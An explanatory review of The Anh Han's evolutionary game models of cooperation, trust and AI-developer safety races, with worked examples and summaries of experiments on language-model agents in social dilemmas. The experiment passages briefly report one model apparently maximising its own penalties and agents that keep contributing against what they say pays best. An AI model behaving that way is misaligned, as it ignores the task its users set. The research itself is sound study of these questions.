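# The Anh Han's review of evolutionary game models of multi-agent behaviour and the AI race

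## What the review covers and how evolutionary game theory works

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread in a population when players copy the ones that earn more. It started in biology, where "copying" meant leaving offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) begins its history with R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why many mammals have about as many males as females, and includes a 1973 paper on animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Economists, sociologists and anthropologists later took up the theory, usually to study habits or norms, which spread because people imitate each other.

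The Anh Han of Teesside University in England leads a group that applies evolutionary game theory to multi-agent systems, meaning any set of decision-makers (programs, robots or people) acting in a shared environment. His review of that work first appeared as a preprint in May 2022, titled *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. *AI Communications* published it later that year as *Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (volume 35, issue 4, pages 327 to 337).

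Unusually for a review, the eleven-page paper covers only one group's work and isn't based on a systematic search of the literature. It therefore shows what Han and his co-authors found, but not whether other people's models agree. It was written for a journal issue showcasing British research. The guest editors, Albrecht and Wooldridge (2022), explain in *Special Issue on Multi-Agent Systems Research in the United Kingdom* that they invited each group to describe its own problems, methods, results and open questions, and published 14 such articles. In the call for papers, *Special issue*, the Alan Turing Institute asked for open challenges "as viewed or prioritised by the group", a phrase Han repeats in his abstract.

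Han sorts the work into four strands:

- The first gives agents some psychology, such as the ability to read intentions, make commitments, trust or feel guilt, and examines when cooperation then spreads.
- The second models races between AI developers who can work safely or cut corners.
- In the third, an outside body pays players to behave well and tries to spend as little as possible.
- The last concerns games with random payoffs, and counts the mixtures of strategies at which every strategy earns the same.

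The paper ends with problems that Han considers open, including the old question of why cooperation exists and the newer one of how to model a society of both people and machines. It covers method in only a few paragraphs. The group's earlier papers explain it more fully, especially *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the source of the AI race model.

### Payoffs and copying

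A game in this sense is a table of payoffs. A payoff is what a player earns from an interaction, and in these models it decides how likely other players are to copy that player's strategy. Take two strategies, A and B, with these payoffs for the player named on the left:

| | Against an A player | Against a B player |
|---|---|---|
| **A player** | 5 | 0 |
| **B player** | 3 | 3 |

A is like joining a shared project that yields something only if the other player joins too, and B is like working alone. Entries are usually written in the form π(A,B), which means the payoff to an A player who meets a B player. Here π(A,B) is 0.

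Which strategy does better depends on what the rest of the population plays. If a share x of the population plays A, an A player earns 5x on average, while a B player earns 3 regardless of what others play. A therefore does better than B only when more than 60% of the population plays A. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Fisher's puzzle about the sexes has the same form, since members of the rarer sex have more descendants on average.

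Classical game theory would analyse this table by working out what each of two perfectly rational players should do, given what the other should do. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, object that this often leads to an endless regress, in which each player thinks about the other's thinking. Evolutionary models don't use this reasoning. Instead, a player compares payoffs with another player and may copy that player's strategy.

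The "perhaps" has an exact form. Suppose a player who uses A has an average payoff of f_A, and happens to look at a player who uses B and has an average payoff of f_B. In the rule that Han uses, the first player switches to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(f_A − f_B))).

The selection strength β sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If β is 0.1 and the B player is ahead by 10, the exponent is 0.1 × (−10) = −1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability of switching is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If the B player were behind by 10, the probability would be about 0.27, so players do sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the probability of switching is always 0.5.

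The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs. With the same β of 0.1, a payoff lead of 100 makes the probability of copying greater than 99.99%. Han notes that weak selection is common in nature, while researchers have reported that strong selection is usual in social settings.

### Mutants, takeovers and the long run

Copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so modellers add mutation, in which a player occasionally picks a strategy at random instead of copying. In a human population, mutation represents error or experimentation.

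Han and colleagues assume that mutation is very rare. When one player tries a different strategy, it either dies out or takes over the population before the next mutant appears, so nearly all the time everyone plays the same strategy. The chance that the new strategy takes over is called the fixation probability.

The calculation goes step by step through the possible numbers of mutants. Suppose a lone A player appears among B players. For each number j of A players, let γ_j be the chance that the next step removes an A player, divided by the chance that it adds one. With the copying rule above, γ_j is simply exp(−β(f_A − f_B)), where the payoffs are those that hold when j players use A. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a population of N players the fixation probability of the lone A player is

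1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + γ_1γ_2γ_3 + …),

where the last product includes every γ up to N − 1. If β is zero, all the ratios equal 1 and the result is 1/N. A mutant with no advantage and no handicap in a population of 100 therefore takes over one time in a hundred, which is a useful yardstick.

We can apply the formula to the table above with 100 players and β = 0.1, the values Han and colleagues use for the AI race. A lone A player earns 0 while everyone else earns 3, and A stays behind until 61 of the 100 players use it. Its chance of taking over is roughly 1 in 300,000. A lone B player in a population of A players also starts behind, earning 3 while the others earn about 4.95, but B pulls ahead once 40 players use it. Its chance of taking over is roughly 1 in 1,700. Both chances are far below the yardstick, but B is about 180 times as likely to take over as A.

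That ratio determines how the population divides its time in the long run. When there are only two strategies, it spends time in all-A and all-B in proportion to the two fixation probabilities, so here it is all-B about 99.5% of the time. With three or more strategies, the modellers calculate a fixation probability for every ordered pair. They then treat the uniform populations as states in a Markov chain, a system with known odds of moving from each state to each of the others, and solve for its stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state. The "frequency" of unsafe development in the race papers is this share. It is an average over an indefinitely long time, so it doesn't indicate when unsafe development would occur.

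The replicator equation is an older alternative for very large populations, in which a strategy's share grows whenever its payoff is above the population average. The equation leaves out chance, so if the population in the example starts with more than 60% A players it ends as all-A, and if it starts with fewer it ends as all-B. It then stays there for ever. In the version with finite populations and rare mutants, the population can leave one state for the other, so researchers can calculate which of the two it will mostly occupy. Researchers still use this rare-mutation shortcut. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) relies on it for most of its results and uses the replicator equation for one part.

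### When the better outcome loses

For two strategies in a large population there is a shortcut that needs no fixation probabilities. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is more likely to take over a population of the other than the reverse, and A is risk-dominant when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

In the example, the left side is 5 + 0 = 5 and the right side is 3 + 3 = 6, so B is risk-dominant. Copying leads the population to B, even though players would earn 5 each if everyone played A and only 3 each if everyone played B.

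Each row's sum is twice the strategy's average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to play A or B. That average is 2.5 for A and 3 for B. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, describe the risk-dominant strategy as the less risky choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do, although both players would gain more if they both chose the other strategy. Traulsen and Hauert equivalently describe it as the strategy that wins from more than half of all starting mixtures. In this example, B wins from any mixture with less than 60% A.

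The gap between what pays best when everyone does it and what spreads is the idea on which the AI race model turns.

The shortcut is exact only in the limit of large populations. Antal and colleagues derive the full condition for N players, under which A is the more common strategy when

π(A,A)(N − 2) + π(A,B)N > π(B,A)N + π(B,B)(N − 2).

The correction arises because players do not meet themselves, so in a small group each player meets noticeably fewer of its own kind. The correction can reverse the result. With payoffs of 10 and 3 for A, and 11 and 1 for B, strategy A passes the simple test by 13 to 12. But A is more common only in populations of 19 or more. The two strategies tie at 18, and B is more common below that.

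### What the method assumes, and a handful of firms

Evolutionary game theory suits a large population of players who watch each other's results, copy what seems to work and seldom try anything new. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, a later brief on the same research, considers 100 development teams, which might be companies or nations. But frontier AI has far fewer serious competitors, and they employ people to anticipate what their rivals will do.

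The size of B's lead depends a good deal on the size of the population. With five players instead of 100, still at β = 0.1, the population is all-B about 61% of the time instead of 99.5%. If β is raised to 1, the figure for five players rises to 99%. For a small group, the long-run shares depend heavily on the selection strength β, and Han and colleagues had no data on AI developers from which to estimate it. They write that such data are hard to get, which is why they used a model. B is ahead in all of these runs, and for this table it would be ahead at any population size.

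Antal and colleagues also point out that under strong selection a population can stay in one state for so long that the long-run average takes a very long time to emerge. In the 100-player example, about 1,700 B mutants would have to appear, on average, before one of them overturned an all-A population. At one mutation in every 500 updates, that would take more than 800,000 updates, or over 8,000 per player, and no firm revises its safety policy that many times. For a real industry, it seems safer to read the long-run shares as showing the direction in which copying pushes, and to remember that the starting point could matter throughout any period of practical interest.

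According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011), the shortcut works for most games if the mutation rate is below 1/(N ln N), which for 100 players is about one update in 460. The exception is games in which the best reply to each strategy is the other one, so that a mixture tends to persist. There the rate must be below exp(−N)/√N, which for 100 players is too small for the shortcut to be useful in practice. In an abstract for a meeting of the DPG, the German Physical Society, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues described an experiment in which volunteers played a simple game on a grid and spontaneously changed strategy more often than many models assume. This is less of a problem when there are two strategies, because Antal and colleagues proved that their condition for which one is more common holds at any mutation rate. However, their proof does not cover games with three strategies,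 such as the race model.

Imitating a successful player makes sense if the same strategy would bring the imitator the same success. According to *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, copying is less plausible when one player's best strategy may give another a low payoff, for instance because the two face different partners. The paper instead uses introspection dynamics, in which players revise their own strategies without copying anyone else's. Copying is arguably also less plausible between a market leader and a struggling start-up, because a strategy that works for one could ruin the other.

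Foresight can also change the outcome. If two firms face the table above, can talk, and believe each other, they can agree on A. Neither then has a reason to break the agreement, since switching to B would cut its payoff from 5 to 3. The 100 copiers, starting from all-B, cannot make agreements, so they move to A only if a lone A player appears and others happen to copy it.

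## Cooperation, commitment and trust between people and machines

In its simplest form, cooperating means giving something up so that someone else benefits. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators then earn 1 point each, and two players who both refuse, or defect, earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

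When players copy one another, defection spreads much more easily than cooperation. With 100 players and a selection strength of 0.1, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators about one time in ten, while a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors about one time in 250,000. For cooperation to spread, either the game or the players must change. Biologists and economists have mostly looked at kinship, repeated meetings, reputation and networks. Han and his co-authors instead gave the players extra abilities, starting with making binding deals.

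### Paying to arrange a deal

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies players who meet only once and know nothing of each other's past. A proposer offers the other player a deal to cooperate and pays an arrangement cost ε to make it binding. A player who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer compensation δ. If the other player refuses the deal, the two don't play and both earn 0.

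Proposers compete with four other types:

- Plain cooperators accept any deal and always cooperate.
- Open defectors refuse any deal and always defect.
- Fake committers accept the deal and defect anyway.
- Free-riders accept a deal and keep it, but never propose one, and they defect against anyone who doesn't ask for a commitment.

With an arrangement cost of 0.25 and compensation of 4, the payoffs are:

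| Other player | Proposer earns | Other player earns | Two of the other type earn, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Plain cooperator | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Open defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | 2.75 | −2 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one has to pay for the deal, so each pays half of ε on average.

Free-riders are the harder problem, because they benefit from every deal without paying the arrangement cost. But they defect against each other, while proposers cooperate with each other. In the risk-dominance test from the previous section, a proposer's payoffs add up to (1 − ε/2) + (1 − ε), or 2 − 1.5ε, and a free-rider's to 1 + 0. Proposers are therefore risk-dominant if ε is below two-thirds. In general, the arrangement cost must be less than two-thirds of the net benefit of cooperation.

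The same test against fake committers shows how large the compensation must be. A proposer's payoffs add up to δ − 1.5ε and a fake committer's to 2 − δ, so δ must be greater than 1 + 0.75ε, which is the cost of cooperating plus three-quarters of the arrangement cost. In the example that comes to about 1.19, and a compensation of 4 is far above it. Raising the compensation further has almost no effect, because fake committers already lose to proposers. Open defectors are no threat, since proposers refuse to play with them.

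Plain cooperators can still replace proposers, because they earn the same rewards without giving any up to arrange deals. Nobody then asks for commitments, and any of the defecting types can spread until proposers return. With 100 players and a selection strength of 0.1, the population in this example consists entirely of proposers about two-thirds of the time, and entirely of open defectors only about 14% of the time.

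Proposers do better still if they ask the other player to share the arrangement cost and refuse to play with anyone who won't. Han and colleagues found that this cost can then be as high as twice the net benefit of cooperation, three times the earlier limit. The required compensation also falls, to the cost of cooperating plus a quarter of the arrangement cost.

They also compared deals with costly punishment, in which a player gives up some payoff to reduce a defector's afterwards, without a prior agreement. At an arrangement cost of about 0.05, punishment had to reduce a defector's payoff by about 14 to produce as much cooperation as deals did. Punishment does better when the cost of arranging or punishing is high, because punishers also punish free-riders.

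All this depends on someone enforcing the deal. If a cheated proposer receives the compensation only some of the time, the average amount received determines whether it is enough. In the example, a compensation of 4 would still be enough if proposers collected it about 30% of the time. This seems a fairly lenient requirement, although the model leaves out court errors and disputes about whether a player really defected.

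### Trust as reduced checking

People often deal with the same partner many times. The best-known strategy for repeated games is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A player using it has to find out what the partner did in every round. This may take real effort for a customer of an online shop or a user of a chatbot, though modellers usually assume it takes none.

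In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) assume that checking a partner's move lowers a player's payoff. Their trusting strategy starts as Tit-for-Tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold, set at 3, the player cooperates and has a 25% chance of checking the partner's move in each round. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to Tit-for-Tat. Trust here means checking less often, which researchers can observe, rather than a feeling.

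Over 50 rounds, a trusting player with a cooperative partner checks about 15 times. If each check lowers the player's payoff by 0.25 and the other payoffs are as before, two trusting players average about 0.93 each per round, compared with 0.75 for two Tit-for-Tat players. If checking did not lower payoffs, the two strategies would do equally well.

Trusting players can also be exploited by a trust-based defector, who cooperates for three rounds and then defects for good. The defector can exploit a player who checks a quarter of the time for about four rounds, and one who checks only 5% of the time for about 18. When the risk-dominance test is applied to the payoff formulas, trusting players beat trust-based defectors at the 25% rate and lose to them at 5%. Trusting players therefore have to keep checking, but checking too often loses the saving that made trust worthwhile.

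The stakes and the length of the relationship also matter. In interactions of about 20 rounds with payoffs 1,000 times larger, trust-based defectors were by far the most common type, because a single betrayal brought such a large payoff. Trusting players returned when relationships were longer, even at high stakes. Adding the two trust-based strategies mostly increased cooperation, but when checking reduced payoffs only slightly and trusting players seldom checked, there was less cooperation than Tit-for-Tat would have produced without them.

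Han infers from this that people will use trust more often with AI systems than with each other. This assumes that machines are harder to check than people, which is plausible but not part of the model. The simulations contain no machines, only a checking cost that the researchers vary. A higher cost also favours trust only up to a point. With the default settings, trusting players were the most common type for checking costs up to about 0.3, and at high costs the population mostly defected. The model therefore also implies that a very opaque machine could lead to less cooperation instead of more trust. Han and colleagues offered their predictions as hypotheses for experiments, which seems appropriate.

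A follow-up, *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), extends the analysis to other games. Reduced checking increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large. It helped in every type of game when players sometimes defected by mistake.

### When AI creators respond to checking

In the 2020 model, every player can use every strategy. Users and AI companies have different choices, so *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts them in separate populations, where members copy the successful members of their own population. Companies are either safe or unsafe. Users can adopt the technology blindly, never adopt it, play Tit-for-Tat, check less after a run of safe behaviour, or check less after a run of unsafe behaviour, by which point they have stopped using the product.

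Their main example has ten rounds. A creator earns 4 per round from a user who adopts, and safety costs 0.5, so a safe creator nets 3.5. An unsafe creator pays a penalty instead and, if it is only 0.1, nets 3.9 per round from a blind adopter. But a user who checks leaves after the first round, which cuts the creator's average over the ten rounds to 0.39. So safe work pays better when at least about 11% of adopting users check.

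A small minority of vigilant users can thus keep creators' products safe for everyone. But that minority bears the cost of checking, while blind adopters get the same safe product without it. Users therefore copy the blind adopters, checking declines, and unsafe work becomes profitable again. When each check cost 0.5, the simulated populations cycled repeatedly through these stages. At about 0.1 per check, vigilance held up well. At 1, users eventually stopped adopting the technology, while creators stayed unsafe.

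Bashir and colleagues also worked out which uniform outcomes are stable in very large populations:

- Nobody adopts and creators are unsafe. This is stable whenever unsafe AI harms its users.
- Everybody adopts and creators are unsafe. This requires that unsafe AI still benefits users on balance, and that the penalty is lower than the cost of safety.
- Everybody adopts and creators are safe. This requires a penalty higher than the cost of safety.

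None of these conditions depends on the cost of checking. That cost affects which outcome the population reaches and how quickly, but in the safe outcome all users adopt without checking, and the penalty alone deters creators from making unsafe AI. If unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty is high, the no-adoption outcome is also stable, so the outcome also depends on where the population starts.

The team then replaced copying with reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own results. With the penalty still at 0.1, creators mostly stayed safe until the cost of checking was much higher, and turned unsafe when it was 2. When the agents tried random actions ten times as often, 56% of creators were safe even at that cost, because the random experimentation kept some agents checking.

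Relaxed checking probably looks safer in this model than it is, because each creator is simplified to be either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The model therefore leaves out creators that behave well until users trust them and then cut corners, as the trust-based defector did in the earlier model.

### Intention recognition and guilt

Instead of declaring their intentions in a deal, players can guess each other's through intention recognition. Han and his co-authors gave some players a Bayesian network, a method for updating probabilities from evidence, to predict whether a partner would cooperate in the next round. It used current signals and the history between the two players, but no information from others about the partner's reputation. In another version, players learned to recognise strategies from a collection of past games. The researchers looked for the smallest share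 of intention recognisers needed for cooperation to become established, and concluded that the ability could improve cooperation and reduce misunderstandings caused by mistakes. Players could change strategy only between generations, so the models don't cover partners who change their minds within a generation.

The guilt models count each player's offences. When the count passes a threshold, guilt-prone players must relieve their guilt by apologising or punishing themselves, which lowers their payoff. Players who do this regardless of how others behave lose out to players who feel no guilt, and cooperation fails. Cooperation thrives only if guilt-prone players act on their guilt solely with partners who do the same. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023), players also lose some payoff when they find out a partner's attitude. Guilt and cooperation survived much larger losses of this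 kind when players interacted only with neighbours on a square grid than when everyone met everyone.

### Outside incentives and random games

Sometimes an outside body with a limited budget, such as the United Nations or a conservation charity, wants a population to cooperate. In the game at the start of this section, with 100 players, defectors earn about 1.02 more than cooperators, whatever the mix of the two. Giving each cooperator slightly more than that would make cooperation the more profitable choice. Rewarding 99 cooperators costs 99 times as much as rewarding one, so the timing of the payments matters.

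Han and his co-authors studied schemes that pay only until the number of cooperators passes a set threshold. Many thresholds did better than paying all the time. The best choice depends heavily on the selection strength, which an outside body would rarely know. On networks, the payer can also choose recipients based on their neighbours, for instance on how many of them cooperate. This becomes difficult when a few players have very many connections, because rewards could then make cooperators easier to exploit and reduce cooperation overall. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) extends the cost analysis to collective-risk games, in which a group must raise enough money to avoid a disaster.

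The last part of the review covers games whose payoffs are unknown. Han and Manh Hong Duong drew the payoffs at random from a normal distribution and counted the mixtures of strategies at which every strategy earns the same. With two strategies and groups of d players, these mixtures are the solutions of a polynomial equation of degree d − 1, so there can be at most d − 1 of them. The expected number is far smaller, but it grows with group size, so larger groups have more ways for the two strategies to coexist. It grows roughly as the square root of d − 1, with at most an extra logarithmic factor, so quadrupling the group size roughly doubles it. For two-player games with n strategies, the expected number of mixtures that include every strategy is 1/2^(n−1), so all the strategies rarely coexist when there are many.

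### Do language-model agents adapt?

These models assume that players move towards whatever earns more, and that players using strategies such as Tit-for-Tat respond to a partner's behaviour. Han's group has been testing whether AI agents built on language models do either.

The early results looked fairly encouraging for the theory. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents decide in each round whether to put 10 units into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. At multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, an agent lost about 6.3, 3.3 and 0.3 units by contributing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more when the loss was smaller, and contributions fell towards the last round. However, each contribution curve averages only six to ten runs, and the models are now old.

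A larger test, reported by Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had worse results. It covered 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with five commercial models, five languages and ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change the best replies or equilibria, yet cooperation changed substantially with scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if their instructions called them selfish than if they were called cooperative, which is hard to see as strategy. They may have misread the task, since the 2025 team suspected Claude 3.5 Haiku of maximising its penalties in one small-payoff condition.

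*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) gives better evidence that agents respond to a partner's record. Agents could spend a coin to verify a partner's answer, and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. They checked a reliable partner far less than an unknown one, much like the trusting strategy above. A single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. Two failures close together caused much more lasting suspicion than two spread apart, even though one of the spread-out failures was more recent, so the agents weren't simply counting evidence.

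The most detailed test is in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which Han co-wrote. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with a known probability. If the players reach the target by contributing 20 each, they all keep 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, they each keep 40 unless the catastrophe happens. For a group that cares only about its average payoff, contributing is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%.

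The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind that firms might deploy in large numbers. When six copies of one model played together at eleven risk levels, the results were:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
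| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Extreme caution could explain this, but not the payments at zero risk, where there is nothing to protect. Qwen's players paid their share for nine rounds, but almost all paid nothing in the last, so their groups nearly always missed the target. They would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous payment. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

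The instructions explain part of this. When the researchers told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok's stayed at 36.7. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. When asked separately which choice paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but they went on contributing the same amount.

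Huynh and colleagues also placed one model among five scripted partners. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best play was also the equal share. They did respond to their partners. For every model but Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with fixed-amount partners, while risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player who always made the best reply.

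Evolutionary models can still apply to agents with fixed habits, because people choose which agents to keep running. The team tested this by applying the usual copying rule to the five models' measured payoffs. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed less than its partners. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini happened at a population of only seven or eight. The winners changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

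## The AI race model: when unsafe development spreads although safe development pays more

The AI race model applies the copying rule to developers who compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Han and colleagues asked when such a race leads developers to neglect safety, and when they would all have earned more by working safely.

In the basic version, two developers race to complete W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a safety cost c. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and completes s steps per round, where the speed advantage s is greater than 1. In each round, the two share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

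Unsafe work carries two risks. The first is detection, which happens with probability p_fo in each round and leaves the developer with no market earnings for that round. The second is a setback, a disaster in which the developer loses everything, including the prize. Its probability is p_r for a developer who is always unsafe and half that for one who is unsafe half the time.

Developers can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, as in Tit-for-Tat.

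### Short races

In a short race, the prize per round (B/W) is so much larger than the round benefit b that the market, the safety cost and detection hardly matter. In the main example B is 10,000, W is 100 and b is 4, so the prize is worth 100 per step. Counting only the prize, the average payoffs per round are:

| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff | With s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
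| Safe | Safe | B/2W | 50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_r)sB/W | 60 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_r)sB/2W | 30 |

The s appears because an unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds. The prize is the same size, but it is averaged over fewer rounds.

Both thresholds follow from this table. A population in which everyone is safe earns more than one in which everyone is unsafe when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)sB/2W, which simplifies to

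p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe work is risk-dominant when its two payoffs add up to more than the two unsafe payoffs. The safe payoffs add up to B/2W and the unsafe ones to 3(1 − p_r)sB/2W, so the condition is

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5 the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide short races into three zones:

- **Compliance zone (p_r above 0.78):** safe work pays more and spreads.
- **Dilemma zone (0.33 to 0.78):** safe work pays more, but unsafe work spreads.
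- **Innovation zone (below 0.33):** unsafe work pays more and spreads.

The example in the table is in the dilemma zone. Developers would earn 50 each if they all worked safely, but copying leads them to work unsafely and earn 30 each.

The dilemma zone contains two games. When p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 here, unsafe work pays more whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the best reply to a safe rival is to stay safe. At 0.7, switching to unsafe work would cut a developer's payoff from 50 to 45, so an agreement to work safely would hold. Copying still favours unsafe work in this range, because a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

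Conditional play does not change these thresholds. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round and then moves at the same speed, so it never catches up or wins the prize.

More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. The first threshold stays the same, since N developers split the prize N ways whether they are all safe or all unsafe. But a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from everyone who is safe, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The second threshold becomes

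p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With s still at 1.5, safe work spreads by itself only if the probability that unsafe work ends in disaster exceeds 0.78 for two developers, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five.

### Long races

In a long race, the prize adds little to each round's payoff, so developers earn mostly from the market. Han and colleagues keep the prize at 10,000 but raise the number of steps to a million, making the prize worth 0.01 per step. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe developers earn 2(1 − p_r) each. Developers therefore earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p_r is above 0.5. The speed advantage does not affect this comparison, because two equally fast developers split the market equally at any speed.

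Detection now matters much more. The threshold becomes 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)), which falls to 0.33 when the detection probability is 50%. Above about 71%, all-safe has the higher payoff even if unsafe work never causes a setback.

Conditional play also matters because a developer who loses the prize can still earn from the market. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer plays safe in the first round and unsafe in every later one. In the paper's formula, the conditionally safe developer earns about 2 per round, while the rival earns 2(1 − p_r). The risk-dominance test is 1 + 2 > 4(1 − p_r), so conditionally safe play risk-dominates unsafe play when p_r is above 0.25.

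When p_r is between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is therefore reversed. At p_r = 0.4, developers would each earn 1.2 if everyone developed unsafely, but conditionally safe play spreads and they each earn 1. This is why Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking in this range, for example by monitoring less.

I don't think that recommendation is justified when there is no detection. The formula includes no risk of a setback for the conditionally safe developer, although that developer works unsafely nearly all the time and, under the model's own rule, the risk grows with the share of unsafe rounds. Including that risk changes the test to 1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r), which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 and closes the gap. Han and colleagues get the same threshold in a variant where one developer's disaster also wipes out the rival's gains.

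Part of the reversed dilemma remains after the correction when unsafe developers can be caught. At a detection probability of 50%, always-safe developers are risk-dominant over always-unsafe ones at any p_r, because they take the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is caught. But developers would still earn more from unsafe work when p_r is below 0.33.

The results for larger groups depend on how the model divides the market. The market's total size is fixed, but every safe developer pays the full safety cost. With b = 4, five safe developers would each receive 0.8 and pay 1, so they would lose money. Han and colleagues use b = 6 for their five-developer runs. Without detection, developers then earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe only when p_r is above 0.83, compared with 0.33 for two developers. This threshold would be lower if the market grew with the number of products.

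### Whose welfare the model counts

"Social welfare" in this model is the developers' average payoff. It excludes users and bystanders, so the innovation zone is the range in which unsafe work is good for developers.

It's easy to add harm to outsiders in a short race, although the paper doesn't do so. Take a safe developer's share of the prize per round as the unit, and suppose that each disaster costs outsiders h units. All-safe is worth 1 per developer, and all-unsafe is worth (1 − p_r)s − p_r·h. All-safe is then better when

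p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h).

With s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.11 when h = 3, and to about 0.01 when h = 50. Developers' own payoffs don't change, so unsafe work still spreads at risks up to 0.78, and most of the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone. Outsiders might also benefit from getting the technology sooner, which would raise the threshold, but the model leaves that out too.

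The paper includes a variant with shared risk, but only between rival developers. When an unsafe developer suffers a disaster, a safe rival loses a fraction of its payoff. This changes nothing in a short race, where the safe rival had no prize to lose. In a long race, it makes unsafe development more common because safe developers earn less against unsafe ones. In both cases, the comparison between all developers being safe and all being unsafe stays the same.

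The way the model values speed also favours unsafe work. Because payoffs are averages per round, finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the same prize worth 50% more, as if the winner could immediately start an identical race. For a single race, ordinary discounting seems more natural. If safe developers need five years and unsafe ones three years and four months, the earlier prize is worth only about 8% more at a discount rate of 5% a year. Replacing s with 1.085 in the two formulas gives a dilemma zone from about 0.08 to 0.69, and the innovation zone almost disappears, even without any harm to outsiders.

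### If the winner doesn't take everything

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise existing models, including Han's own, for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races. They point out that open-source and commercial AI models coexist and specialise, and that laboratories can share safety tests or agree to share exceptional profits. They still think AI development is often "winner-takes-most" and that many severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users.

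The upper threshold depends on how the prize is awarded. In the two-developer short race, it would fall from 0.78 to 0.60 if the runner-up received a quarter of the prize. The model also assumes that the prize disappears when an unsafe winner suffers a disaster. If a safe rival could instead finish the race and collect the prize, the upper threshold would be (3s − 1)/(3s + 2), or 0.54. Neither change affects the lower threshold, so both would narrow the dilemma without removing it.

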